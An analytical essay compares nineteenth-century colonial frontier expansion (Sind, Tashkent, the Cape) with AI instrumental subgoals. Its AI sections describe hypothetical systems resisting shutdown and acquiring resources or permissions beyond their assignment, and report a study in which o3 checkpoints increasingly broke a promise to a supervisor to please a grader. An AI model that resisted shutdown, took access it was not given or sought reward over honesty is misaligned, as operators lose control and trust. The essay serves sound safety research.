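# Where the comparison between colonial frontier expansion and AI instrumental subgoals breaks down

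## What is being compared: frontier expansion and AI subgoals

In the nineteenth century, officers at the edges of European empires repeatedly took land that their governments had not told them to take. Many justified this by saying that the territory they already held was unsafe while the country next to it stayed disorderly or hostile. Each annexation moved the border outward, where it met new neighbours. Some writers on AI risk see a resemblance between this pattern and the prediction that an AI system pursuing almost any goal will try to get resources and access and to keep running, because those things help with nearly everything.

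### How a frontier moves

A government or trading company holds a border, and its officers regard something beyond it as a danger, such as raiding, a civil war, a ruler they mistrust or a rival empire. An officer advances to remove the danger. If he succeeds, the new border is often longer and further from home, with unfamiliar people on the other side, and he or his successor faces the original problem again with more to protect. An empire can grow this way without anyone wanting one, as long as someone at each point wants the existing holdings to be safe.

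The usual name for this pattern, the "turbulent frontier", comes from historian John Galbraith's article *The "Turbulent Frontier" as a Factor in British Expansion* (1960). Galbraith wrote that the businessmen who increasingly dominated British imperial policy in the first three quarters of the nineteenth century regarded the empire as an expensive relic and expected colonies to pay their own way. Parliament had declared its opposition to aggression in India in a 1784 law. Yet the empire kept growing. Galbraith argued that disorder just beyond a colonial border drew governors into annexing the disorderly district, whatever the metropole (the home government) thought of the expense. He drew his cases from India, Malaya and South Africa.

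The central figure in such cases is the "man on the spot", an official or officer at the edge of an empire who acts on his own judgment. Contemporaries complained about such men. Galbraith cites an 1853 pamphlet in which the free-trade politician Richard Cobden blamed a Burmese war on a commodore who, Cobden alleged, had acted against his instructions. *Borders* (Simpson 2021) describes how local administrators on British India's north-western and north-eastern frontiers led a burst of border-making in the 1860s and 1870s, much of it against their orders.

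Russian officials described their own advance in much the same way. In a circular to Russia's representatives abroad on 21 November 1864, the foreign minister, Alexander Gorchakov, wrote that "the greatest difficulty consists in knowing how to stop." The British, his main intended audience, thought this hypocritical, though there is some reason to think he meant it. They were still arguing about it in May 1885, when the Duke of Argyll asked the House of Lords to reprint the circular (Hansard). The circular shows that people at the time knew the argument, but it is weak evidence that the mechanism operated, because Gorchakov had an obvious interest in convincing others that expansion was something that happened to Russia.

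### Seizure first, permission afterwards

Galbraith's thesis explains why an officer might want to advance, but it explains less about how he could get away with it or why a reluctant government would then keep the land. Nicholas Anderson's book *Inadvertent Expansion* treats those two questions most fully. Anderson, a scholar of international relations, uses "inadvertent expansion" for territorial expansion that people on the periphery of a state or empire plan and carry out without authorization from leaders in the capital. First, someone on the periphery takes the territory, which he calls "unauthorized peripheral expansion". Then leaders in the capital learn what has happened and decide to keep it, which he calls "subsequent central authorization".

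Anderson opens with the British conquest of Sind, now the Pakistani province of Sindh. In late 1842 Charles Napier, a major general of the East India Company, decided on his own authority to seize it. He considered its rulers tyrannical and untrustworthy, and therefore a threat to the empire. But he wrote in his journal that "We have no right to seize Scinde; yet we shall do so", which makes it hard to believe the threat was his only reason. In February 1843, with a force of about three thousand, he defeated an army nearly four times as large, deposed the local rulers and declared the country British.

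When the news reached London, the Company's directors condemned Napier and called for the return of the territory. The prime minister, Robert Peel, privately called the affair "unconscionable folly". The cabinet kept Sind anyway. William Gladstone, one of its members, later recalled that "the mischief of retaining it was less than the mischief of abandoning it". Britain had gained a territory the size of New York State, with nearly two million inhabitants, and its central government had played almost no part in the decision.

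The governor-general of India, Lord Ellenborough, defended the conquest in a letter to Queen Victoria, which Anderson quotes at length. Ellenborough wrote that a balance among several states kept the peace in Europe, but that the British had overthrown every balance in India. As a result, "to exist we must continue to be supreme", and the least sign of weakness would unite everyone against them. This is the turbulent frontier stated as a general rule. A state that must be supreme over all its neighbours can't stop at any one annexation, because there is always another neighbour beyond the new border.

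Anderson explains the first step as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal, here the capital) delegates a task to another (the agent, here the officer) who knows more about local conditions and wants something slightly different. Leaders in the capital have to think about the whole empire, the other great powers and politics at home, so a frontier raid seems small and distant to them, but it is an immediate problem for the officer. He also has good reason to expect his country to back him whatever he does, so he takes risks he would not take if he had to bear the consequences alone.

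The second step depends on what the seizure has already changed by the time leaders in the capital hear of it. The army has spent money and lives, so handing the land back looks like waste. Politicians and the public rally to their countrymen. National prestige, which nobody had staked on the territory before, now seems to depend on keeping it. Anderson weighs these pressures against geopolitical risk, meaning the danger of economic isolation, war with a regional power, or a crisis with another great power. Leaders who expect such trouble are far more likely to refuse to keep the territory. They sometimes refuse for other reasons. In 1835 the British colonial secretary, Lord Glenelg, gave up his agents' claim to the Transkei region of South Africa, partly because he thought the land worthless and partly because the treatment of its people had revolted the public.

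Anderson collected 258 instances of territorial expansion by great powers between 1816 and 2014 and classified each as intentional or inadvertent. Nearly one in four was inadvertent, a share that Anderson (2022) had also reported in *Push and Pull on the Periphery*. Seven of the nine great powers had at least one inadvertent case, and these cases date from 1818 to 1932.

The one-in-four figure covers only territory that great powers gained. Historians rarely record a seizure that the capital handed back, as Anderson acknowledges, so the figure is not the chance that an officer's gamble would pay off. Whether an advance was unauthorized can also be disputed, since an order may be tacit, as some historians think it was when Russian troops took Tashkent in 1865. And the figure counts unauthorized advances of every kind. The motives Anderson lists for them are a real threat across the border,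 valuable land and a sudden chance to take it, promotion, and glory. Only the first is Galbraith's mechanism, so the figure doesn't measure how often danger beyond the border drew officers forward.

Anderson also insists that calling a conquest "inadvertent" excuses nobody. An officer can seize territory without orders only on a frontier that earlier governments built, mostly on purpose, and the leaders who kept his conquest could have refused it.

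### Goals, and the means that suit almost any goal

The AI half of the comparison began as theory, well before there were AI agents to observe. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a system with harmless goals can still be harmful. He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Among these were protecting themselves and acquiring resources.

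Omohundro's standard example is a chess-playing robot. In a 2008 talk on the paper, whose transcript he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he argues that the robot plays no more chess if somebody turns it off. Any action that lets somebody turn it off therefore scores very badly against the robot's own goal, and a robot that chooses actions by that goal will act to prevent it. The argument that the robot will seek resources has the same form. More space, time, energy and matter make almost any goal easier to achieve, and the goal of playing chess gives no weight to the people who had those resources before. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) shortened the self-protection argument further and reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining it to friends.

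Most people now discuss instrumental subgoals in the form that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave them. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes an agent's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, from its instrumental subgoals, which it pursues because they help with something else. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of drivers, who have all sorts of destinations but nearly all stop for fuel. Someone who didn't know where a car was going could still predict that it would stop at a petrol station.

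Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain subgoals would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology, and acquiring resources. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) describe the thesis as a refinement of Omohundro's drives and add a mathematical model of it.

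Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that most people file tax returns without having a drive to do so; they file because not filing leads to trouble that would get in the way of their other goals. The thesis doesn't assume that the machine feels greed or fear. It also doesn't predict which particular steps an agent will take, only the kinds of things those steps will tend to secure. There is a gap between the two parts of the thesis, because something can be useful without being worth the effort of getting it. Bostrom acknowledges this, saying that agents may do better to leave resources alone if they lack the technology to acquire them easily or have rivals of similar power. His main case is a superintelligence, a hypothetical system whose reasoning about means and ends far exceeds any human's, with no serious rivals.

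Some early critics, discussed by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, argued that cooperation and trade are also useful for almost any goal, so intelligent systems would be pushed towards decent behaviour. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that this holds only while cooperating yields more than taking resources would. More recently, Sharadin argued in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and asked whether any existing philosophical account is adequate. The obvious candidate, which Bostrom's wording suggests, is that promoting a goal means raising the probability of achieving it.

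### The two chains side by side

| Step | Colonial frontier | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An officer has a territory to hold | A system has a goal to achieve |
| What prompts the next gain | Disorder or a rival beyond the border | More resources, access or running time would raise the chance of success |
| What the agent gains | Neighbouring land | Money, computing power, permissions, continued operation |
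| Why one gain leads to another | The new border has dangers of its own | Some chance of failure remains, and a further gain would reduce it |
| What the centre does afterwards | The home government keeps the land or gives it up | Developers or operators allow the gain, reverse it or restrict the system |

The two chains have one step in common, the fourth. In both, the agent wants something as a means, to make a holding secure or a task succeed, and the means is never complete. Bostrom's illustrations come close to the colonial case. He imagines a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. He argues that it would still have reason to gather resources from far beyond, partly to build ever stronger defences around the planet, and that this "might well continue indefinitely" even as each addition brought less. In another example, an agent wants only to make 32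 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. It stops only when it has something better to do or when checking has a downside.

The shared step repeats for different reasons in the two cases. On the frontier, conquering one neighbour produces another, so each gain recreates the problem. The paperclip agent's problem shrinks with every check, but it keeps checking because the next check takes almost no resources. If checking took slightly more, the agent would stop, whereas an officer who believes the new border is about to collapse may keep going even when this takes enormous resources.

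Who pays the cost also matters. By Bostrom's reasoning, the British Empire should have been a poor setting for endless acquisition because conquest was expensive and there were rivals. Cost-conscious men in London reached the same conclusion, but expansion continued partly because the men who chose it didn't pay for it. An AI agent that runs up charges on its operator's account is in a similar position, unless its goal or training gives those charges some weight.

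### Which differences count

Four differences between the columns look important enough to test. First, colonial officers often faced people across the border who might attack them. In the AI argument, subgoals come from optimization, a search for whatever scores best on some measure, and no enemy is required. Second, officers took land, which is fixed in amount and was usually already held by somebody else. An AI system may want processor time, which others then can't use, but it may also want data, which it can copy without depriving anyone. Third, letters took months to reach an officer, but he marched at walking pace. A message reaches an AI agent at once, but the agent may act in seconds. Fourth, officers depended on home for money, troops and promotion, though they could often live for a while on what they found locally. An AI system depends on electricity and hardware that somebody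 else may or may not be able to withdraw.

A difference between frontier expansion and AI subgoals weakens the comparison only if it changes a step on which the conclusion depends, so the conclusion has to be stated first. Suppose the conclusion is that an agent with a limited assignment can end up taking much more than anyone at the centre intended, because each gain looked like a sensible way to protect or complete the assignment.

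Napier's soldiers wore uniforms, but no step in the chain involves clothing. Adolph Lüderitz is roughly a control case. He was a trader who annexed territory in what is now Namibia without government authorization, and it still became Germany's first overseas colony. Since the mechanism works with or without uniforms in the colonial cases, their absence from the AI case has no bearing on the comparison.

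When Commodore George Lambert set off the Second Anglo-Burmese War in 1852, a reply to a message sent from London took about four months, and for that long nobody there could have stopped him. Anderson's statistics, which link inadvertent expansion to places without a telegraph connection, suggest that this delay mattered. Without it, the first of his two steps would be much harder, because the agent has to finish before anyone with authority can intervene. An operator can send an AI agent an instruction in a fraction of a second, but whether it arrives in time also depends on how fast the agent works and whether anyone is watching. If an agent completes its work in a minute while its operator is at lunch, the operator can no more stop it than London could stop Lambert.

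A relevant difference between the two cases can therefore either weaken the prediction about AI or make the AI case worse. The absence of an enemy is another example. If officers expanded only because of real threats, and AI systems face none, the historical cases lend less support to the prediction. But if AI subgoals arise without any threat, the colonial remedy of making peace with the neighbours has no counterpart, and the AI case is worse in that respect.

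## How real and how local the threats on colonial frontiers were

Russia's advance on Tashkent in 1864 and 1865 is a good case for checking whether frontier officers were responding to real dangers. The commander, Mikhail Cherniaev, gave a written reason for nearly every move. His orders survive, as do his superiors' complaints and a chronicle from the other side, so historians can compare what he reported with what was happening.

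By the mid-1850s Russia had built two lines of forts southward through the Kazakh steppe, one from Orenburg and the other from Western Siberia. Their southern ends were more than 1,000 kilometres apart. Beyond the gap was the Khanate of Khoqand, a Muslim state of about 1.5 million people that had also been expanding. It had captured Tashkent early in the century, built forts in the steppe and taxed Kazakh nomads whom Russia regarded as Russian subjects. In December 1863 Tsar Alexander II ordered his army to join the two lines.

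### From Aulie-Ata to Tashkent

The plan for joining them was vague, which mattered later. Morrison (2014), in *Russia, Khoqand, and the Search for a “Natural” Frontier, 1863–1865*, traces it through the letters of the war minister, Dmitry Miliutin. The new border was to run along the Qara-Tau mountains to the town of Aulie-Ata, then move south at some favourable time to the river Arys and the town of Chimkent. Miliutin did not say who would judge when the time was favourable, and none of the men who drew the line had seen the country.

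Cherniaev left the end of the Siberian line in spring 1864 with 2,500 troops and 4,000 camels. He had orders to take Aulie-Ata, so he did not need an emergency to justify the advance, and he cited none. He met no resistance at three Khoqandi forts on the way and stormed the town on 4 June. Rain had kept the defenders from firing their matchlocks, and most of the two hundred or more prisoners he sent back were apparently over sixty. This garrison accounted for little of whatever danger Khoqand posed to Russia. On 6 June he wrote to his father that he had reached the final goal set for the year.

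A month later Cherniaev was marching on Chimkent, about 160 kilometres to the south-west. He told the governor-general of Western Siberia that Khoqandi forces were growing daily and that he had to protect Aulie-Ata and the nearby nomads. Khoqandi troops were indeed massing at Chimkent, which lay on the only known road from Aulie-Ata to Turkestan, a town that a second Russian column had captured in June. A small detachment from that column had also wandered towards Chimkent without telling him, and a much larger army under Alimqul, Khoqand's effective ruler, surrounded the detachment. With 1,400 men, Cherniaev rescued it and won a fight outside Chimkent, but he was too weak to take the city and went back to Aulie-Ata.

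In July the danger was real but only about a month old. Khoqand was gathering troops near two towns that Russia had just taken from it.

By September the danger had shrunk. In August Cherniaev had written to the general staff asking whether Russia should wait until Khoqand, with European help, had an army equal to Russia's own. Anderson, in *Inadvertent Expansion*, calls this "characteristic threat inflation", which seems fair. Khoqand did ask the British in India for help during the war, but they refused. In the same letter Cherniaev announced that he had decided to conquer Chimkent "on my own responsibility". He set out on 12 September with 1,700 men and took the city on the 21st. In July he had given the growing concentration of Khoqandi troops as his reason, but the number in the city had fallen by the time he set out. Attacking a weakened enemy is sound tactics, so the timing doesn't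 prove that he had stopped worrying about the road.

Miliutin complained that extending the frontier this far had never been part of the plan, although his own January orders had named Chimkent. Gorchakov, the foreign minister, explained that the orders named the town because the ministers had thought it lay on their side of the Arys. When Miliutin heard that Chimkent had fallen, he asked who could guarantee that Cherniaev would not find it necessary to take Tashkent next, and then Khoqand, "and there will be no end to it".

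Cherniaev had decided to move on Tashkent within days of taking Chimkent. On 25 September he reported rumours that the emir of Bukhara, who ruled a neighbouring khanate, wanted to take Tashkent. He said he meant only to forestall the emir if circumstances allowed, not to occupy the city. He had no orders to attack, but he took 1,500 men and assaulted the walls, mistakenly believing that his guns had breached them. He lost 16 dead and 62 wounded.

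Cherniaev left the assault out of three reports he sent in mid-October. The governor-general learned of it from private letters and demanded to know how a reconnaissance had become the storming of a city of 100,000 people. Cherniaev replied in December that he had been trying to stop the Khoqandis from gathering a force there. He put that force at 15,000 horsemen against his own one and a half squadrons of Cossacks, which left out most of his men. His explanation had also changed, from forestalling Bukhara in September to driving out Khoqand in December.

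### Gorchakov's dilemma and Khoqand's choices

Gorchakov wrote his circular of 21 November 1864 between the two attacks on Tashkent. Its famous remark about the difficulty of stopping is part of an argument that a state with unruly nomads on its border faces a dilemma. It must either "abandon its frontier to perpetual disturbance" or push further and further into their country, at greater expense with each step. Gorchakov argued that Russia should absorb the nomads, because nobody could catch them or hold them to order, but should stop where the land of farmers and traders began. Russia could deal with these neighbours because they stayed in one place and had a more settled government. He assured the other powers that Russia had now reached the edge of their land, at Chimkent.

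The dilemma leaves out the possibility of agreeing a border with Khoqand, which already governed part of the steppe. Mullah Muhammad Yunus, Alimqul's lieutenant, described several chances to do so in a chronicle written about forty years later. In March 1864, because the frontier had been quiet, he advised sending an embassy to Russia. Alimqul put it off to deal with a crisis in Kashgar, and by the time that was over Russia had taken Turkestan. That summer, according to the chronicle, a Russian envoy suggested a border on the Arys. Alimqul was more concerned with people than land, and refused because he would lose control of a tribe on the Russian side.

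In December Alimqul attacked near Turkestan, where about a hundred Cossacks held off an army that the Russians put at 10,000. A few weeks later Mullah Yunus reopened talks about a border. Cherniaev refused to return Chimkent and proposed a roadside inn halfway to Tashkent as the boundary. Alimqul reportedly agreed that peace would be good for the country, but he turned the proposal down because he expected his people to accuse him of leaving Muslims under Russian rule.

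Morrison doubts that Cherniaev meant any of this seriously, and Mullah Yunus wrote with much hindsight. Even so, his chronicle makes it hard to treat Khoqand as mere "disturbance". Alimqul had to keep his followers and faced critics at home, and he misjudged his position at least as badly as the ministers in St Petersburg misjudged the Arys.

Cherniaev's orders for 1865 conflicted. On 2 February Miliutin told Orenburg that Cherniaev was to undertake nothing without specific orders and reinforcements. Gorchakov wrote that the government had decided not to annex Tashkent. But on 25 February the new governor of Orenburg, Nikolai Kryzhanovskii, asked Cherniaev to help the party in Tashkent that wanted to break with Khoqand, and to make the city a separate state subject to Russia. Cherniaev set out in late April with 1,300 men and twelve guns, again citing the emir of Bukhara, although Kryzhanovskii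 had also asked him to wait for the governor's visit that summer. Various sources say Cherniaev did not want to share the glory.

Cherniaev cut off Tashkent's water and besieged the city. Its ruler, Alimqul, attacked with 6,000 men and died in the battle, while the Russians had only twenty wounded. Inside the walls, one group favoured Russia and another Bukhara, and one night a Bukharan force slipped in and took over the defence. Cherniaev had been citing this danger since the previous September, but it became real only after he had begun starving the city and his troops had killed its ruler. He wrote that withdrawing would give the emir of Bukhara enormous prestige. On 15 June he attacked with 1,950 men against some 30,000 defenders. Inhabitants who supported him helped his troops get in, and Tashkent surrendered two days later, by which time twenty-eight Russians had died.

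Those casualty figures suggest that the threat was real but local. Khoqand could not have driven Russia out of the steppe, but it could surround a detachment or cut a road, and an officer with 1,400 men, hundreds of kilometres from help, had good reason to fear that. Cherniaev exaggerated these dangers when he wrote to people far away.

### Disobedience or a tacit order

The historian David MacKenzie, Cherniaev's biographer, saw the conquest as a contest between St Petersburg and its disobedient generals. He argued that distance encouraged ambitious commanders to commit the government to a course that contradicted its policy. Anderson builds on this account. Cherniaev was often the capital's only source on the region, and replies took months to reach him, so he could exaggerate a threat, act on it and report afterwards.

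Morrison (2014) makes the fullest case against this view in *‘Nechto Eroticheskoe’, 'Courir après l'ombre'?*. The Russian half of the title, "something erotic", comes from the diary of the interior minister, who wrote that Cherniaev had taken Tashkent, that nobody knew why, and that there was something erotic about everything Russia did on its distant borders. Historians have quoted this for decades as evidence that the government had lost control. Morrison points out that the interior minister did not sit on the committee that dealt with Central Asia, whose members had been arguing about Tashkent for years.

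A governor of Orenburg proposed advancing to Tashkent in 1858. His successor, Alexander Bezak, proposed it again in 1861, mainly because of the cost of the existing forts. The forts and their garrisons cost up to 700,000 roubles a year, while the tax on the nomads' tents brought in no more than 200,000. Settlers around the forts had failed to grow enough grain. Bezak concluded that the only solution was to advance to the farmland and timber near Tashkent. The governor of Western Siberia, Alexander Duhamel, called this chasing shadows and warned that expenses would rise the further Russia went. He suggested making Tashkent a client state instead, which is roughly what Kryzhanovskii later told Cherniaev to do.

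Morrison adds that steppe expeditions needed thousands of camels and a detailed budget, so St Petersburg had to approve nearly all of them. He finds no particular Khoqandi aggression behind the 1863 decision to resume the advance, although fear of Khoqandi attacks was one motive, along with supply and the wish for a defensible border. Ministers also adjusted their reasons to suit the reader. When the army's needs on the frontier failed to persuade Gorchakov, Miliutin told him that a position in Khoqand would let Russia threaten British India, but left this argument out of the paper the two men then gave the tsar.

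In his later book *The Russian Conquest of Central Asia*, Morrison calls the disobedience explanation inadequate for the conquest as a whole. Russia had been expanding aggressively since the late 1830s and covered most of the distance in the 1840s and 1850s. He thinks officials assumed that a great power subdues its weaker neighbours, especially "turbulent" ones. If so, "turbulent", the word Galbraith borrowed for his theory, was partly a judgment that officials had brought with them.

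The two sides disagree less about events than about what to call them. Morrison concludes that Cherniaev set the timetable of the advance but not its direction, and Anderson says almost the same about Chimkent. Tashkent is harder to judge. Morrison is right that nobody could have made it a client state without first expelling the Khoqandi garrison. But in January 1865 Cherniaev told a friend that he would already have driven the Khoqandis out if his instructions had allowed it, so he knew they didn't. A month later, a letter from Kryzhanovskii gave him an opening. It seems fair to call the result "tacitly authorized" and its timing "disobedient". Morrison also claims that Russia would have attacked Tashkent sooner or later, which is plausible but impossible to check.

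MacKenzie and Anderson's Cherniaev seems a better match for a misbehaving AI system because he exceeds a limited assignment, delays the bad news and cites whichever danger suits him. But on their reading the threat explains little, because he wanted glory as well as safety. His case is therefore closer to instrumental convergence than to the turbulent frontier. Taking the next town would have served an officer who wanted security, promotion or fame, so someone who didn't know which of these Cherniaev wanted could still have predicted which way he would march.

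In Morrison's reading, the trouble began when ministers sent an officer into country they did not know to find a border that was secure, cheap to supply and marked by a natural feature. No such border existed. Miliutin came to see that a river would not work as a boundary because an army has to hold both banks. He hoped for a ridge somewhere between Chimkent and Tashkent and left the choice to Cherniaev. After Tashkent fell, Cherniaev got permission for an outpost further south, and Kryzhanovskii came to agree that the city could not live off its own resources. Another officer used similar arguments to justify taking Khujand in 1866.

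The AI counterpart of this is a system that faithfully pursues a badly specified goal. Morrison's account also makes the two cases more alike, because a shortage of grain and timber would have given Russia a reason to advance even if no enemy threatened it. But the comparison is supposed to illustrate an agent taking far more than the centre intended, and the capture of Tashkent is a poor example of that if powerful people at the centre had wanted the city all along.

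### Cattle and land on the Cape frontier

Britain seized the Cape Colony in 1806 for its harbours on the sea route to India and had little interest in the interior. But Dutch-speaking farmers had already spread some 400 miles east of Cape Town, into country where Xhosa chiefdoms grazed their cattle. Young men in both societies expected to settle new land of their own. *Colonial Discourse and the Colonisation of Queen Adelaide Province, South Africa* (Lester, 1998) describes what followed when successive governors, all soldiers, tried to set a clear boundary between them.

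Xhosa men raided the farmers' cattle, partly in return for lost land and partly because cattle were wealth. The farmers complained, and in 1812 troops destroyed homesteads and crops and drove the followers of the chief Ndlambe east across the Fish River, into the territory of his nephew and rival, Ngqika. The two chiefdoms now had to compete for less land, and both raided the colony more. The British backed Ngqika, and when Ndlambe overthrew him in 1819, they intervened to restore him. Ndlambe then attacked the garrison at Graham's Town. The governor responded by clearing the Xhosa, including Britain's ally Ngqika, out of a further belt of land. It was supposed to stay empty, but colonial farmers soon settled there.

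Under what colonists called the "spoor law", a farmer who reported stolen cattle could call out an armed party to follow the tracks. The party took at least as many animals as the farmer had lost from the first homestead it came to, often with little concern for who had stolen them. Lester calls this a licence for plunder. The practice angered even the Xhosa who still had their land, and some of them began raiding too.

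About 4,000 British settlers arrived in 1820, and at first they disagreed about how bad the raids were. In 1823, 374 of them signed a statement warning of "a war of mutual extermination". More than 170 petitioned the governor, blaming the raids on official trade restrictions that left the Xhosa no other way to get colonial goods. Many settlers profited well from that trade, legally or not. Thomas Philipps, one of a minority of educated settlers who sympathized with the Xhosa, wrote that the colonists had driven the nearest Xhosa onto their neighbours' land and could hardly expect peace. Then wool became profitable, and sheep needed pasture. From 1831 the *Graham's Town Journal* complained constantly about raiding and called on the government to punish the raiders by confiscating their land. The traders and the sheep farmers both described real raids in ways that suited their business.

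In December 1834 Xhosa chiefdoms launched a coordinated attack on the colony. Maqoma, whose people the colonists had expelled from their land three times, led it. The danger to settlers was real. The attackers killed twenty-four of them within hours, and by the time the Xhosa surrendered the next year, forty-three colonists were dead and 765 farms had been burnt or looted. The new governor, Benjamin D'Urban, had arrived with instructions to settle the frontier by treaty, but in May 1835 he annexed about 7,000 square miles as Queen Adelaide Province. He and his commander, Harry Smith, argued that the Kei River would make a shorter and safer line of defence, and they planned to expel the hostile Xhosa beyond it.

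The expulsion failed because troops could not dislodge the Xhosa from the mountains. The annexation thus moved the danger inside the colony, which now had roughly 74,000 Xhosa subjects, many of whom it had just been fighting, and 1,300 soldiers to control them.

The Xhosa had no single policy towards the British. The chief Phatho passed the British intelligence during the war, and afterwards largely decided which of his followers would appear before their court. Another chief, Mhala, ignored a British official's summons, saying he was going to a dance. The people of Hintsa, the senior chief beyond the Kei, had not launched the attack, but Smith held him hostage for payment in cattle, and Smith's men killed him when he tried to escape.

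Officials in London heard more than one side of this. John Philip, a missionary who ran the London Missionary Society's work at the Cape, wrote to allies in Parliament that the expulsions and the spoor law had caused the war. Philip was not neutral, since he had long wanted Britain to rule the Xhosa because he thought nothing else would protect them from the colonists. But his letters gave the colonial secretary, Lord Glenelg, a second account to compare with D'Urban's, which made it harder to exaggerate the threat. Glenelg, who was also under orders to save money, told D'Urban that after so many expulsions the Xhosa had had "a perfect right to hazard the experiment" of attacking. In December 1836 the government gave up the province and replaced annexation with treaties.

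Even so, some of the fear was out of proportion. In *Bantu, Boer, and Briton*, Macmillan (1929) recalls that in 1835 people feared a rising that would spread all the way to Cape Town. He writes that by about 1854 the wars had broken African resistance and such a rising was no longer a prospect, yet the fear persisted among white South Africans "without real justification". He describes the colonists' expansion as driven by its own momentum, while the British government mostly tried to hold it back.

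### Sorting the threats

These cases contain four kinds of threat. An existing threat predated the empire's latest advance. An exaggerated threat was real but smaller than reported. A self-made threat was also real, but the empire's own earlier moves had largely produced it. A pretext was a danger that someone cited to justify a step he wanted to take anyway.

| Kind | Central Asia | The Cape |
|---|---|---|
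| Existing | Khoqand's competing claim to tax and govern the steppe nomads | The struggle over grazing land that Britain inherited in 1806 |
| Exaggerated | A Khoqandi army modernized with European help | A rising that would reach Cape Town |
| Self-made | Khoqandi troops massing at Chimkent after Russia took Aulie-Ata and Turkestan | Heavier raiding after the expulsions of 1812; Maqoma's attack |
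| Pretext | Probably the emir of Bukhara in September 1864 | Claims of stolen cattle that farmers used to enlarge their herds |

The most serious dangers are in the self-made row. The existing row has the least in it, and its entries are conflicts between two expanding societies more than threats by one against the other. A case can also move from one row to another. When Cherniaev first cited a threat from the emir of Bukhara, it was a rumour. Nine months later the emir's troops were defending Tashkent, and he later declared war, partly because the city had fallen.

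The danger on colonial frontiers was mostly local, since it came from particular neighbours at particular places, but the reasons for advancing were much broader and included grain prices, wool, prestige and plans that ministers had been discussing for years. The threats were real in that people on the frontier did get attacked, but the danger did not come first and prompt the expansion. On both frontiers the worst attacks followed advances, and officers then cited them as grounds for advancing further.

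The contrast between an officer with an enemy and an AI system without one is therefore weaker than it looks. Officers often had reasons to expand that involved no enemy, and they often created the enemies they did have. An AI system might do something similar. If it tries to protect its task from interference by taking access it was not given, it gives its operators a new reason to interfere.

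## How optimization produces subgoals without an enemy

An AI system can seek resources or access because it works out that they would help with its task. It can also seek them out of habit, if behaviour that secured them tended to earn reward in training. Nobody has to threaten the system in either case, which is the main reason to doubt that its subgoals have much in common with a colonial officer's.

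### Planning with spare resources

Suppose an operator wants a report by morning, and the system can run its analysis on one processor or reserve a second as a backup. If it ranks plans by their chance of finishing on time, the plan with two processors ranks higher, because one of them might fail. That ranking is enough to make reserving the second processor a subgoal. If the operator moves the deadline to next week, the second processor adds almost nothing to the chance of finishing on time, and the system has little reason to reserve it.

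Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved a more general result, using a model in which the world consists of separate regions and an agent can use resources gained in one region to carry out its plans in another. The agent is "indifferent" to a region if nothing that happens there affects how well it achieves its goal. Such a region may still offer a "cheap lunch", a course of action that yields new resources and eventually replaces any it used, as solar panels eventually generate the energy that went into making them. If the agent can do this with resources it was leaving idle, adding it to the plan never makes the plan worse, and makes it better if the new resources allow some action that the best plan needs. So an agent can have a reason to take things from people whose fate makes no difference to its goal.

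The condition about permanent cost matters a lot. Russia's steppe forts would have failed it because they cost far more to maintain than the nomads paid in tax. Any resource whose owner fights back hard enough would fail it too.

### Habits from training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader, often another program, scores the attempts. Each round of training makes whatever the model did in high-scoring attempts more likely, including behavior the grader never checked.

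Suppose a model attempts a coding task ten times, and in four of the attempts it asks for wider file permissions than it needs. Three of those four attempts succeed, as do three of the other six. If training simply made the model imitate its six successes, the share of attempts with an excessive request would rise from 40% to 50%, even though the grader checked only whether the code worked. In its simplest form, the Price equation from evolutionary biology says that the change in a trait's frequency equals the covariance between the trait and success, divided by the average success rate. Here that is 0.06 divided by 0.6, or ten percentage points.

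*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning, starting with a toy model that is little more than a table of probabilities for different actions. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action, but some actions also had a trait correlated with that quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. If none of the available actions had the trait, its frequency could not change. So training can strengthen the habit of grabbing permissions only in a model that already grabs them occasionally.

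*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) examines more broadly which training pressures make a trait spread. Its mathematical framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute (processors and the time on them), more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Simple arithmetic suggests why. If 10,000 training updates are split evenly over ten environments, a strategy that works in only one of them gets 1,000 updates of practice. If the same updates are split over 1,000 environments, it gets ten. A strategy that works in every environment gets all 10,000 in both cases.

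One such strategy is to work out what the grader rewards and do that. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, this reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in its initial frequency raises the diversity needed by a roughly constant factor.

But "work out what the user wants and do that" is an equally general strategy. As long as the grader rewards what the user wants, both strategies earn the same reward, so training favors neither. Variety in training favors both over narrow tricks, and reward-seeking gains an advantage over helpfulness when the grader makes mistakes. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* emphasizes that how likely each pattern was before training also matters.

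### Whether models learn to seek reward

This makes reward-seeking hard to detect, because a model that aims at the grader's approval looks like a helpful one whenever the grader is right. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) got around this problem by changing what models believed about their graders. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, which included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers used training rather than a prompt because a model might disbelieve prompted information or recognize a test.

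They then gave the copies a task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. An early version of o3 broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

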